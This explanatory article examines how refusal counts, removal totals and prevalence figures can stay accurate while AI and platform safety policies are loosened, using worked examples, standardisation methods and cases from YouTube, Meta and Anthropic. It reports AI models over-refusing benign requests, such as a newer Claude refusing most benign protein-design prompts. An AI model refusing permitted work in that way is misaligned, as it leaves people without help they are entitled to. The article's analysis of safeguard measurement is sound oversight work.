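# Why accurate refusal statistics can hide a silently weakened safety policy

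## What a refusal statistic counts, and what a safety policy consists of

Companies that run AI models or online platforms publish statistics about what they stop. An AI developer may report how many requests its models declined or how many accounts it banned, and a social network may report how many posts it removed. *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes removal totals as a simple and effective way to show users and regulators that moderation is happening.

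Such a total can be correct to the last digit while the rules behind it have grown weaker. YouTube supplied an example in December 2024. According to The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, the company told its moderators that a video in the public interest could now stay online with half of its content in breach of the rules. Until then the limit had been a quarter. YouTube put the change in training material and made no public statement. In the first three months of 2025 it removed 192,586 videos for hate and abuse, 22% more than a year earlier. Anyone who followed only that total would have concluded that YouTube had become stricter. (The rise doesn't prove that the exemption had no effect, since without it the total might have been higher still.)

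A system's safety policy is everything that determines what the system refuses or removes: the written rules, the topics and products they cover, the exemptions, the threshold at which an automated detector flags a violation, and the action that follows. A silent loosening is a change to any of these that lets more through without the company telling the people who read its statistics.

### From one request to a published figure

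Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, documents its process in enough detail that a reader can follow a single request through it. Suppose a biologist asks Claude Fable 5 how a particular virus enters human cells.

A safety policy starts with written rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "constitution", a collection of rules that separates biology content to block from content to allow. The rules block virology, because people can use the same knowledge for medicine or weapons, but allow help with reading a lab result. The rules also have a scope. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company applies similar biology restrictions to Opus 5.5 but lighter ones to the less capable Opus 5.

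A classifier, a smaller AI system trained to recognise the blocked content, then applies the rule to the biologist's question. Classifiers generally produce a score, and the system treats a request as a violation if its score is above a set threshold. An engineer who raises the threshold lets more requests through without changing the rule's wording.

Exemptions can override the result of a safety check, so two people can send the same sentence and get different outcomes. Anthropic runs a verification programme that gives life-science organisations more permissive safeguards, and it is also adding "trust signals" from the user's account to its checks.

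If no exemption applies and the classifier fires, the system can refuse outright, as Anthropic's does when someone tries to extract a model's internal reasoning. It can also stop partway through an answer or hand the request to a less capable model, which for biology on Fable 5 is Opus 5. If a user breaks the rules, the company can ban the account.

The log's contents depend on how the system handles a declined request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a developer's own software calls the model, a declined request comes back as a normal response with a field set to "refusal" and a category, such as "bio". If the developer has turned on automatic hand-over to a second model and that model answers, the field shows an ordinary ending instead. The refusal is then recorded only in a marker of the hand-over and in a record of the separate attempts. For about an hour afterwards,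 the system can send later questions in the same conversation straight to the second model. Those turns contain no refusal because no model declined them.

Under the same rule and threshold, a biologist who asks ten virology questions in a row could generate ten refusals, or one hand-over followed by nine turns that look uneventful. A count that relies on the classifier's "refusal" field would also miss cases where the model declines in its own words or answers only the harmless half of a question.

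Finally, whoever adds up the entries has to decide which ones count. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some outside testers of Fable 5 scored a flagged task as a failure, while others let the older Opus 4.8 retry it. One tester, Artificial Analysis, recorded hand-overs to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index.

Content on platforms follows a longer path, which the British regulator Ofcom describes as upload, a check against databases of known material, publication, detection by classifiers or user reports, review and removal, and then appeals. The rules for counting removals matter just as much. Meta's *Content actioned* counts a removed Facebook post with four photos as five pieces of content, but the same post removed from Instagram as one. Meta excludes spam and fake accounts that it blocks as they are created, which would likely add millions a day to the count.

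Any change made before the logging step alters which events happen, but the log still records those events accurately. If Anthropic took toxicology off the blocked list, raised the threshold, or admitted another thousand laboratories to its verification programme, fewer refusals would enter the log and the published total would still be correct. The total also changes with the traffic mix, the share of each kind of request that arrives. Wei, Zufall and Jia, in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, similarly note that a rise in a platform's hate-speech takedowns may reflect more hate speech, more moderation or a changed policy, and that the count alone is not enough to tell which.

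### The figures in common use

TSPA warns that companies use the same names for different metrics. The meanings below are the usual ones.

| Figure | What it measures | What it needs besides the log |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal (or denial) count | Requests that the system declined in a period | Nothing |
| Refusal rate | Refused requests divided by all requests in a stated set | A choice of set |
| Flag rate | Share of items that a detector marks for review or other handling | A count of all items checked |
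| Prevalence | Share of content views that go to content violating the policy | A grader and a sample of views |
| Precision | Share of enforcement actions that were correct under the policy in force | A grader and a sample of actions |
| Recall | Share of all violations that the system caught | A grader and a sample that includes what the system missed |
| Appeals and overturns | Users' challenges to decisions, and the decisions the company reversed | Users who take the trouble to appeal |
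| Incident tally | Events that an organisation recorded as incidents | A definition of "incident" and a way of noticing one |

A grader is the person or model that decides whether a sampled item breaks the policy. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy distinguishes operational metrics, which come straight from the log, from evaluation metrics, which need a grader's judgement. Davy criticises the EU's Digital Services Act, which obliges platforms to publish transparency reports, for requiring almost entirely operational metrics.

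Precision is the share of items the system acted on that violate the policy, and recall is the share of violating items that the system acted on. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision on Facebook at around 91%, so about nine in every hundred actions hit content that the rules allowed. That figure doesn't measure how much violating content the system missed. The policy also determines which items count as violations, so a company that rewrites its rules changes what both precision and recall measure.

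Platforms estimate prevalence by sampling. According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), at least two reviewers label each item in a sample of content views, and a third breaks ties. Pinterest's *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that draws samples daily and uses a language model to label them.

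Wei and colleagues point out that recall can be calculated from prevalence if prevalence means the share of posts that violate the rules. If 0.5% of a platform's million posts violate the rules and it correctly removes 4,000, it has caught 4,000 of 5,000 violations, a recall of 80%. The calculation doesn't work with Meta's and Pinterest's figures, which are shares of views, so one widely seen post can count as much as thousands that few people saw.

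Davy explains that appeals can't substitute for a measure of precision, because many people whose content a platform wrongly removes never appeal, and the tendency to appeal varies between groups. The choice of denominator also matters. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans. The overturned bans are about 11% of appeals but about 0.4% of all bans.

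The same Anthropic release lists 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child-exploitation cases. Most came from matching uploads against known images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones. A better classifier would raise the total even if users' behaviour stayed the same.

### Accuracy, comparability and relevance

Official statisticians have long judged statistics on several separate qualities. The European Union's regulation on official statistics defines accuracy as the closeness of an estimate to the unknown true value. Comparability concerns how differences in concepts, tools and procedures affect comparisons across places or over time. Relevance is the degree to which statistics meet their users' needs. An accurate refusal statistic correctly counts what its label describes, a comparable one counts the same thing each period, and a relevant one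 tracks harm, which is what most readers of a safety statistic want to know about.

Companies have put most of their checking into accuracy. Facebook's logs miscounted some posts in late 2018 and early 2019, and Facebook (2019) published corrected figures for the three affected quarters. Meta later hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to examine its numbers for the last quarter of 2021. The auditor found them "fairly stated, in all material respects", but declined to give any assurance about Meta's enforcement policies or how Meta applied them. It also noted that the effects of policy changes show up in the numbers for the period when Meta makes them. The audit opinion is proper, but it is not evidence that the rules stayed the same.

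Comparability is harder to keep, and Meta's *Getting better at measurement* acknowledges that changes to policies and methods "inherently change the metrics calculations themselves". A company can fix a logging error by recounting, but after a rule change someone has to grade the old items under the new rule or the new items under the old one. Sometimes only the label on a figure changes. In August 2025 Anthropic described its bans as a response to breaches of its Usage Policy; by January 2026 it had added its terms of service and its list of supported regions to the stated grounds. The measuring procedure can also change. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence in its next reports.

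A volume count may have little to do with harm, as an example from Meta shows. If spammers post the same malicious link ten million times and Meta removes every copy, the count of removed content rises by ten million, even though the attack was crude and perhaps few people saw it. Prevalence is closer to harm because it reflects exposure, but TSPA considers views a poor measure for something like human trafficking, where the people responsible avoid attention. Refusal counts for AI models have a more basic weakness as a measure of harm, because any harm comes from the requests that the model answered.

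### Loosening, correction and silence

A company may have good reason to want fewer refusals, because a model can over-refuse, meaning it refuses requests that the policy allows. Correcting over-refusal lowers the refusal count, but so does loosening the policy to allow requests it previously stopped on purpose. A fall in the count therefore does not establish which change occurred.

Anthropic's change to Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell fewer false positives from a weaker policy, even when a company explains the change. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely harmless. It then rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it and reported that biology hand-overs had fallen by about 85% in its tests. The company presented the drop as a reduction in false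 positives and said it had verified that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use requests.

If that is right, the change was mostly a correction. But Anthropic had blocked the safety margin on purpose, so the policy itself also changed. The 85% figure would be the same if the classifier had also begun to miss some dangerous questions. To settle this, an outsider needs to know which requests now get through, but a count of hand-overs includes only those that don't.

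Anthropic announced that change, so it was not silent. Whether a change is silent depends on who was told. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes an earlier dispute over the same model, this time about a restriction. Anthropic had disclosed in a 319-page safety document that Fable 5 would pass some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model, but it did not notify users when this happened. After complaints, it apologised and made the hand-over visible. Similarly, YouTube's moderators knew about the new exemption, but people reading the removal totals did not.

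A policy can also be loosened without anyone deciding to loosen it. In 2022 The Verge reported, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that a software bug had weakened Facebook's downranking, which shows dubious posts to fewer people. The bug dated from 2019 and began to have a noticeable effect in October 2021. Fortune (2022) relayed an internal estimate that the bug had raised views by as much as 30% worldwide, and complained that the internal report didn't specify how many posts had benefited. Meta replied that the bug had caused only small, temporary increases in its internal metrics and had not applied to content that met the threshold for deletion. A count of deleted posts therefore could not have shown the bug's effect.

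## How a refusal count stays level while the rule is loosened

The count of deleted posts did not cover the Facebook bug. But a count can also stay level when a company loosens the rule that produces it, if a change in traffic at about the same time offsets the effect.

### The count as a sum

Sort the requests that a system receives in some period into categories. The expected number of refusals is

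*R* = Σ *n*ₖ × *r*ₖ

where *k* labels a category, *n*ₖ is the number of requests in it, *r*ₖ is the probability that the system refuses a request of that kind, and Σ means adding up over all the categories. Users determine *n*ₖ. The safety policy largely determines *r*ₖ, since a rewritten rule, a new exemption or a higher threshold each changes the refusal probability in at least one category.

A model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time, so refusal is a matter of probability. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) found a story-writing prompt that appeared word for word in ten logs of real chatbot conversations. GPT-4 Turbo refused it nine times and answered it once.

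A published total gives *R* and nothing else. With three categories, that leaves six unknowns and one equation. Here is an invented system in which the company halves the refusal probability for borderline requests while the number of borderline requests doubles:

| Category | Requests before | Refusal probability before | Refusals before | Requests after | Refusal probability after | Refusals after |
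|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2,000 | 95% | 1,900 | 2,000 | 95% | 1,900 |
| Borderline | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 | 20,000 | 30% | 6,000 |
| Benign | 988,000 | 0.2% | 1,976 | 978,000 | 0.2% | 1,956 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.99% | 9,876 | 1,000,000 | 0.99% | 9,856 |

The total number of refusals falls by 20. Chance alone would typically move a total of this size by about 70 in either direction, so no reader could distinguish the drop from random variation. The refusal rate doesn't show a change either, because it rounds to 0.99% in both periods. Yet the number of borderline requests that the system answers rises from 4,000 to 14,000.

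Kireyev's logs suggest that real traffic shifts can be larger than a doubling of one kind of request. Some of the logs come from WildChat, a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models, and they identify the exact model version behind each conversation. Among conversations that a moderation tool had given at least a slight risk score, one fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4% in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024. Kireyev's statistical model predicted refusals from each prompt's content and risk score, and adding the date barely improved its predictions. The most likely explanation is that people were asking for different things. If OpenAI had cut every refusal probability to a third over those months, the rate would have ended at about 8.5%, almost the same as in November.

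### Holding the traffic mix still

Demographers have had a remedy since the 1840s. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace it to a dispute over the health of English districts. Edwin Chadwick wanted to compare the districts by average age at death. F. G. P. Neison, an actuary, objected that no two districts had the same mix of ages, and recalculated each district's figure as if it had the capital's mix.

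This is direct standardisation, and it carries over to refusals without any change. Take the new refusal probabilities and apply them to the old traffic mix:

2,000 × 95% + 10,000 × 30% + 988,000 × 0.2% = 6,876

That is 30% fewer refusals than the original 9,876. The loosening that was missing from the raw total is now plain.

Keiding and Clayton also describe a method by the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa that splits the change in a rate into two parts and treats both periods alike. The first part is the change in each category's refusal probability times the average of its old and new traffic, added up over all categories. The second is the change in each category's traffic times the average of its old and new refusal probabilities, added up the same way. In the example, the looser rule accounts for −4,500 refusals and the shift in traffic for +4,480, so the total falls by only 20.

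Some AI researchers already make this kind of correction. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 openly downloadable language models and asked, among other things, whether they refuse more often when a prompt concerns a particular demographic group. Raw refusal rates are a poor guide, because a group that features in more of the toxic prompts will have a higher rate even if the model treats every group alike. So Al Hasan and Biswas computed a composition-adjusted rate for each group:

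adjusted rate = (refusal rate on the group's benign prompts × benign share of the whole benchmark) + (refusal rate on its toxic prompts × toxic share of the whole benchmark)

This is direct standardisation with two categories. The gap between the raw and adjusted rates reached 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model. Those corrections are modest next to the threefold drift in Kireyev's logs, though a benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, unlike live traffic. With only two categories, if one group's toxic prompts are nastier than another's, the adjusted rates still contain that difference.

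The traffic mix can even reverse which of two models refuses more often. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts, a third of them benign, a third borderline and a third dual-use (involving toxins or especially dangerous pathogens). On this equal mix, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 75.0% and GPT-5.5 refused 65.8%. Few laboratories would send such a high share of dual-use requests. If 90% of the prompts were benign, 9% borderline and 1% dual-use, the same measured refusal probabilities would give overall rates of 39.2% for Opus 4.6 and 57.7% for GPT-5.5.

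### What an outsider needs

Anyone can redo that last calculation because Weidener and colleagues published a refusal rate for each tier. To standardise a company's figures directly, an outsider needs the number of requests in each category in a base period, the share of each category refused in the later period, and assurance that the categories mean the same thing in both periods. Companies can be reluctant to release these details. *SIRF* (2026), a paper on a risk-control system in commercial use, reports relative changes but withholds absolute volumes, exact thresholds and the breakdown by channel, citing compliance.

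Indirect standardisation is a less demanding option, which applies the old refusal probabilities to the new traffic. In the example, the old rule would have produced 1,900 + 12,000 + 1,956 = 15,856 refusals. The company reported 9,856, which is 38% fewer. Keiding and Clayton point out that this method doesn't require a breakdown of the observed cases. A company could therefore publish its refusal probabilities once, and after that publish only its total refusals and the number of requests per category. The 38% differs from the 30% above because it describes the new traffic instead of the old. For comparisons over many quarters, the direct method is better because it weights every quarter by the same mix of requests.

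Different companies would also have to agree on that mix. *Age Adjustment Using the 2000 Projected U.S. Population* (Klein and Schoenborn, 2001) reports that American health agencies used to adjust death rates to the population of 1940, 1970 or 1980, which made their results hard to compare. In 1998 the health secretary told the department's agencies to use the projected population of 2000.

The result can also depend on how finely the categories are divided. Keiding and Clayton reproduce a calculation by the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard, who compared the mortality of doctors with that of other men. In the data, 341 doctors died between 1815 and 1870. National death rates predicted 301 deaths, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But many doctors lived in Copenhagen, where mortality was high, and separate rates for the capital, the provincial towns and the countryside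 predicted 392 deaths.

A broad "borderline" category can mislead in the same way. Suppose half of its requests are virology questions, which the system refuses 80% of the time, and half are toxicology questions, which it refuses 40% of the time. The average is 60%. If toxicology grows to three quarters of the category, the average drops to 50% even though the company has changed nothing. Westergaard advised subdividing until further division stops changing the result. But small groups give unreliable rates, as Klein and Schoenborn note. Dividing the 2,000 severe requests into fifty groups would leave about 40 in each.

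### When the categories themselves change

Standardisation fails, sometimes completely, if the company redefines its categories along with its rules. Suppose the company reduced the refusal probability for the 20,000 borderline requests in the second period to 30% by permitting half of them outright and continuing to refuse 60% of the rest. It then reasonably decides that requests it permits are benign, and moves those 10,000 into the benign category.

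The new table shows refusals for 95% of the 2,000 severe requests, 60% of the 10,000 borderline requests, and 0.2% of the 988,000 benign requests. It matches the table from before the loosening except for 20 benign refusals. An outsider with the full breakdown for both periods would conclude that the policy had not changed.

Health statisticians face the same difficulty whenever the International Classification of Diseases changes. The tenth revision, which the United States adopted for deaths from 1999, treated pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions than the ninth had, so pneumonia became much less likely to count as the underlying cause of a death, even if just as many people caught it. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Caution on Assessing Trends in Infant Causes of Death* explains that a coding change can create misleading trends and mask real ones.

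The remedy is to classify the same records twice. For *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001) assigned causes to a large sample of 1996 death certificates under both revisions. Dividing the new count for a cause by the old one gives a comparability ratio, which analysts can use, with some care, to adjust older figures to the new classification.

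An AI company could classify the same sample of requests under both the old and new definitions of "borderline". In the example, the new definition covers half as many requests as the old, a ratio of 0.5. The ratio alone would show that the definition had changed. To recover the 30% figure, an outsider would also need to know how often the system refused the requests that changed category.

### Raising the threshold or improving the classifier

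When a classifier decides, *r*ₖ depends on where the scores in each category fall relative to the threshold. Suppose harmless requests score 30 on average and violating ones 60, and each group's scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The two curves overlap, so wherever the threshold is set, some harmless requests will score above it and some violations below it.

Suppose 100,000 harmless and 2,000 violating requests arrive, and the threshold is 50. The company could either raise the threshold to 55 or retrain the classifier so that harmless requests score 23 on average and violations score the same as before.

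| | Harmless requests flagged | Violations flagged | All flags | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 2,275 | 1,683 | 3,958 | 317 |
| Threshold raised to 55 | 621 | 1,383 | 2,004 | 617 |
| Better classifier, threshold still 50 | 347 | 1,683 | 2,030 | 317 |

Retraining and raising the threshold each cut the number of flags roughly in half. Retraining does this entirely by flagging fewer harmless requests, while raising the threshold nearly doubles the number of violations that get through. Either change could produce a fall like the 85% drop in Anthropic's biology hand-overs.

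*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) shows this trade-off in practice, in tests of detectors that look for signs of risk in a model's internal activity. At the thresholds used, the main detectors blocked most of the harmless requests that the researchers had matched to harmful ones. Some alternative classifiers blocked fewer but missed many harmful requests. Results on one set of harmless prompts also did not carry over to legitimate requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, so even the benign category may need subdividing.

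A small move in the threshold is likely to matter most for borderline material. The system in *SIRF* has a class called Gray for undecided cases, whose scores bunch in the middle of the range. Its developers concluded that no useful threshold existed for this class and left those cases to an older model. They also used the newer system to review the cases the older model had flagged, escalating about 10% of them and releasing some users who had been wrongly flagged. This review would not change a count of the older model's flags.

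The refusal count can also stay the same when a company raises the threshold and improves the classifier at the same time. Suppose half of the original 10,000 borderline requests are in English, where the system refuses 90%, and half are in other languages, where the classifier performs worse and the system refuses only 30%, for a total of 6,000 refusals. The company then installs a classifier that works equally well in every language. The system would now refuse 9,000 requests at the old threshold, but the company raises the threshold until the system refuses 60% in every language, which brings the total back to 6,000.

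The system now answers 2,000 English requests, up from 500. It stops as many borderline requests as before, so it is debatable whether the policy as a whole is looser. But it answers 3,000 borderline requests that the new classifier would have stopped at the old setting.

### Growth, substitution and persistence

Traffic growth is probably the most ordinary thing that can hide a loosening in a refusal count. If traffic stays the same, halving the borderline refusal probability in the original example removes 3,000 refusals. At a refusal probability of 0.2%, another 1,500,000 benign requests would add 3,000 mistaken refusals and restore the total to exactly 9,876. The refusal rate would fall to 0.40%, but the extra benign requests would have diluted it to 0.52% even without the loosening, so the company could attribute the drop to growth without saying anything false.

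Extra refusals of benign requests can also offset lost refusals of harmful ones. If the system starts refusing only 50% of severe requests instead of 95%, it loses 900 refusals. An increase in benign refusals from 0.2% to 0.29% replaces almost all of them, bringing total refusals to 9,865. The system now answers 1,000 severe requests instead of 100, and it also annoys more ordinary users.

There is good evidence that how often a model refuses benign prompts can vary independently of how often it answers toxic ones unsafely. Across 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found essentially no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.032). Airavata, an Indian model, had high rates of both on one benchmark, refusing 40.7% of the benign prompts and answering 11.7% of the toxic ones unsafely.

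Weidener and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 90.9% of their prompts, up from 75.0% for Opus 4.6. Refusals of benign prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, and 21 of the 23 prompts that only the newer version consistently refused were benign. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt, so there was no loosening to hide. But on the benchmark's equal mix of benign and dual-use prompts, the rise in benign refusals would have offset, and so concealed, a fall in dual-use refusals from 100% to about 57%.

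Substitution can also happen within a category. Cao (2026), in *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, notes that a model can refuse different requests under two personas and still have the same refusal rate. This is the reason for measuring a flip rate, the share of identical requests whose outcome changes.

Repeat attempts inflate the refusal count because every refused request is counted, even when the same person sends several. If 1,000 people each make one request and the system refuses 90% of them, there are 900 refusals and 100 people get an answer. If the company then loosens the rule so that the system refuses 60%, and everyone refused tries once more, the first round produces 600 refusals and the second 360, for a total of 960. Refusals have gone up, even though 640 people now get an answer.

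How much people retry depends on who they are. In one group of GPT-3.5 Turbo users in Kireyev's data, 78% of the non-empty messages sent after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Many people in that group sent a blank message, which made the model generate another reply, often with the refused content.

Elsewhere refusals put people off. Kireyev could measure the effect precisely for 13 combinations of model and user group, and in seven of them a refusal made the user less likely to send another message, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. If this kept people away for good, refusals would decline under a constant rule. Should a tenth of the 6,000 borderline requesters who were refused give up, the next period would have 9,400 borderline requests and 5,640 refusals. (Kireyev measured only whether people carried on with the same conversation, so the size of any lasting effect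 is a guess.)

A loosening could reverse this process. People who had given up would discover that the system now answers them, ask more often and tell others. In the worked example the doubling of borderline traffic was a coincidence, but the looser rule might well have caused it. Direct standardisation would then understate the consequences of the loosening. With the old traffic, the system would answer 7,000 borderline requests under the new rule instead of 4,000. It actually answered 14,000, and people might never have made the other 7,000 requests under the old rule.

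## Prevalence, precision and appeals when the rule itself changes

Removal counts depend heavily on traffic, so platforms also have graders judge samples of content. They calculate evaluation metrics such as prevalence, precision and recall from these judgments. Davy compares operational metrics, such as removal counts, with police records, which omit unreported crimes. Criminologists therefore also ask samples of the public whether they have been victims. Platforms have an easier task because they can inspect anything their users post.

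Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) compared measuring prevalence to sampling air to estimate the concentration of pollutants. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), Meta called prevalence its most important metric and the one by which it "most objectively" judged its progress. By then, its systems found over 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it, but Meta pointed out that this share doesn't measure what the systems missed.

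Prevalence is partly independent of enforcement. If a company raises its enforcement threshold, more violating posts stay up, people see them, and some of those views enter the sample, so prevalence rises, as it should. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* describes Pinterest's system, which uses risk scores from the enforcement models to help choose which items to sample. The system picks risky items more often, then gives each of them less weight to cancel their extra chance of selection. When the researchers made the scores much less reliable in a simulation, the margin of error widened by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

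The grader still needs a standard to judge by, however, and for evaluation metrics Davy takes that standard to be the platform's own rules.

### The rule inside the formula

Pinterest's researchers define prevalence as

θ = Σ *C*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ / Σ *C*ⱼ

where *j* runs over everything that anyone viewed on a given day, *C*ⱼ is the number of views of item *j*, and *Y*ⱼ is 1 if the item violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The rule enters through *Y*ⱼ, which depends on "the policy definition in effect on that day". Meta works in much the same way. Its reviewers label samples by guidelines based on its Community Standards, and when auditors examined its figures for late 2021, Meta specified that they covered only the policies in place during that quarter.

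Suppose a company samples 100,000 views. Sixty are of type A content and 40 are of type B content, both of which the rule prohibits. The company then drops type B from the rule. By the next sample, views of type B have doubled.

| | Views of type A | Views of type B | Prevalence under the rule in force | Prevalence under the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 40 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| After | 60 | 80 | 0.06% | 0.14% |

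The company reports a 40% drop in violating views, but over the same period, views of material it previously prohibited rose by 40%. The reported drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because with a sample of this size the 95% margin of error on an estimate of 0.10% is about 0.02 percentage points. A careful statistician would confirm that prevalence, as the company defines it, had fallen.

The company may have had good reasons to permit type B, and a reader who agrees with them may be happy with 0.06%. But views of type A didn't change, so the drop isn't evidence that the platform shows people less of it. If the company relabelled its old sample under the new rule, as Pinterest periodically does, the prevalence would be 0.06% in both periods.

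Dropping something from a rule therefore lowers prevalence, while raising a threshold increases it. A company that does both at once can report the same prevalence as before. Suppose it drops type B from the rule, and a higher threshold lets views of type A grow from 60 to 100. Reported prevalence stays at 0.10%. Under the old rule it would be 0.14% even if views of type B had stayed at 40, and 0.18% if they had doubled.

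### When the grader changes

Graders make errors, and some of these errors matter a great deal when violations are rare. Let *r* be the grader's recall, the share of violating views that the grader recognises, and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of harmless views that the grader wrongly labels as violating. Then, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* sets out,

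measured prevalence = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

If 1,000 of a million views violate the policy, θ is 0.1%. A grader with a recall of 0.9 finds 900 of them. If its false-positive rate *f* is also 0.1%, it wrongly labels 999 of the 999,000 harmless views as violations. The total is 1,899, or 0.19%, about 90% too high, and more than half of the supposed violations are harmless. Missing a tenth of the violations can lower the figure by at most a tenth, but the false-positive rate applies to almost every view on the platform.

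Anyone who knows *r* and *f* can solve the equation for the true prevalence:

θ = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction when false positives make up about a tenth of that figure, or when the grader's bias grows large enough to look like a real trend. Estimating a very small *f* is laborious because someone has to check many harmless items to find the few that the grader got wrong.

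If the grader's error rates stayed the same, a reader could still learn something from the trend. But suppose the company retrains the grader and cuts *f* from 0.1% to 0.01%, while true prevalence doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. With recall still at 0.9, the measured figure is 0.19% both times, so the drop in *f* hides the doubling of violating views.

Perhaps more often, a better grader finds more violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) recorded a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook and attributed it to better training for the people who label the samples. It added that the rise did not mean the platform had more violating content.

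Replacing human graders with AI models doesn't remove the problem, because the models differ too. On one of Pinterest's expert-labelled test sets, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 18 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's. A company that switched from one to the other could noticeably shift its prevalence figure without changing the written rule.

The same equation describes a rule change. In the example with types A and B, the old rule would count 140 violating views in the second period. A grader who applies the new rule without error finds 60 of them, a recall of 43% under the old rule.

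### What Meta changed in January 2025

Meta changed both its written rules and its enforcement in January 2025. It announced the changes publicly, so they were not silent like YouTube's new exemption. They are still a useful test because Meta publishes more kinds of figures than most companies and has commented on them in each report.

The written change concerned hate speech. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025), written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to platforms' terms, compares the old and new wording. The section, now called "hateful conduct", no longer bans comparing protected groups to filth or disease, denying that a group exists, or calling for people to be excluded from toilets or sports on the basis of sex or gender. New passages expressly permit allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation, and arguments for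 keeping women or men out of certain military, police and teaching jobs.

The enforcement changes were much broader. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company kept searching proactively for illegal and high-severity violations but relied more on user reports for less severe ones. It also audited its automated systems, switched off those that made too many mistakes, and raised the thresholds for others. In some cases, it required several layers of review before removing content.

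The two kinds of change should affect prevalence in opposite ways. A post that insults a group in newly permitted terms no longer counts as a violation, however many people see it. A graphic video that stays up because of a higher threshold still counts each time someone watches it, as long as the rule on graphic videos and the reviewers' guidance stay the same.

Meta's summary of that first quarter describes the thresholds and the switched-off systems in some detail. It mentions "more speech" but doesn't list the statements that were no longer violations. Someone who read only the summary would have little reason to suspect that Meta now defined hate speech more narrowly.

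### Removals and mistakes

Meta's enforcement fell sharply. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reported that Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful conduct on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025, the lowest figure since 2018. Meta reported 17.4 million for the last quarter of 2021. Spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in a single quarter.

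As with any removal count, the drop in removals for hateful conduct could reflect the narrower rule, weaker enforcement or a change in what people posted. In the same quarter, a software bug also reduced removals under Meta's policy on organised hate. Meta's decision to wait for complaints was directly visible in another metric, the share of removals it made before any user complained, which fell across a range of policies.

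Meta put more emphasis on its mistakes. It estimated that in December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day, and that one or two of every ten removals may have been wrong, excluding its actions against large spam attacks. Meta reported that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, but Engadget noted that it had not explained how it calculated this figure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis.

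If "mistakes" means the number of wrongful removals, then

mistakes = removals × (1 − precision)

and a company can halve its mistakes by halving its removals. In the following invented example, the platform has 1,200,000 violating posts in each period, and one removal in twenty leads to an appeal.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| Mistaken removals | 100,000 | 50,000 |
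| Correct removals | 900,000 | 450,000 |
| Violating posts left up | 300,000 | 750,000 |
| Appeals | 50,000 | 25,000 |

Fifty thousand people whose posts broke no rule are better off. But the system is no better at distinguishing violations from innocent posts, and for every wrongful removal it avoided, it also left up nine violating posts that it would previously have removed. Recall fell from 75% to 37.5%.

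Meta's precision probably improved somewhat. The December 2024 estimate implies precision of 80% to 90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) contained the company's first published precision figures, more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, according to Meta, the averages were around 91% and 92%.

Even so, better precision is unlikely to account for the whole reduction in mistakes. If the error rate in the United States fell from 20% of removals to 10%, a 75% reduction in mistakes would still require removals to fall by half. If the error rate stayed at 10% throughout, removals must have fallen by 75%. The comparison is rough because the published precision figures are worldwide, while the 75% reduction is for the United States.

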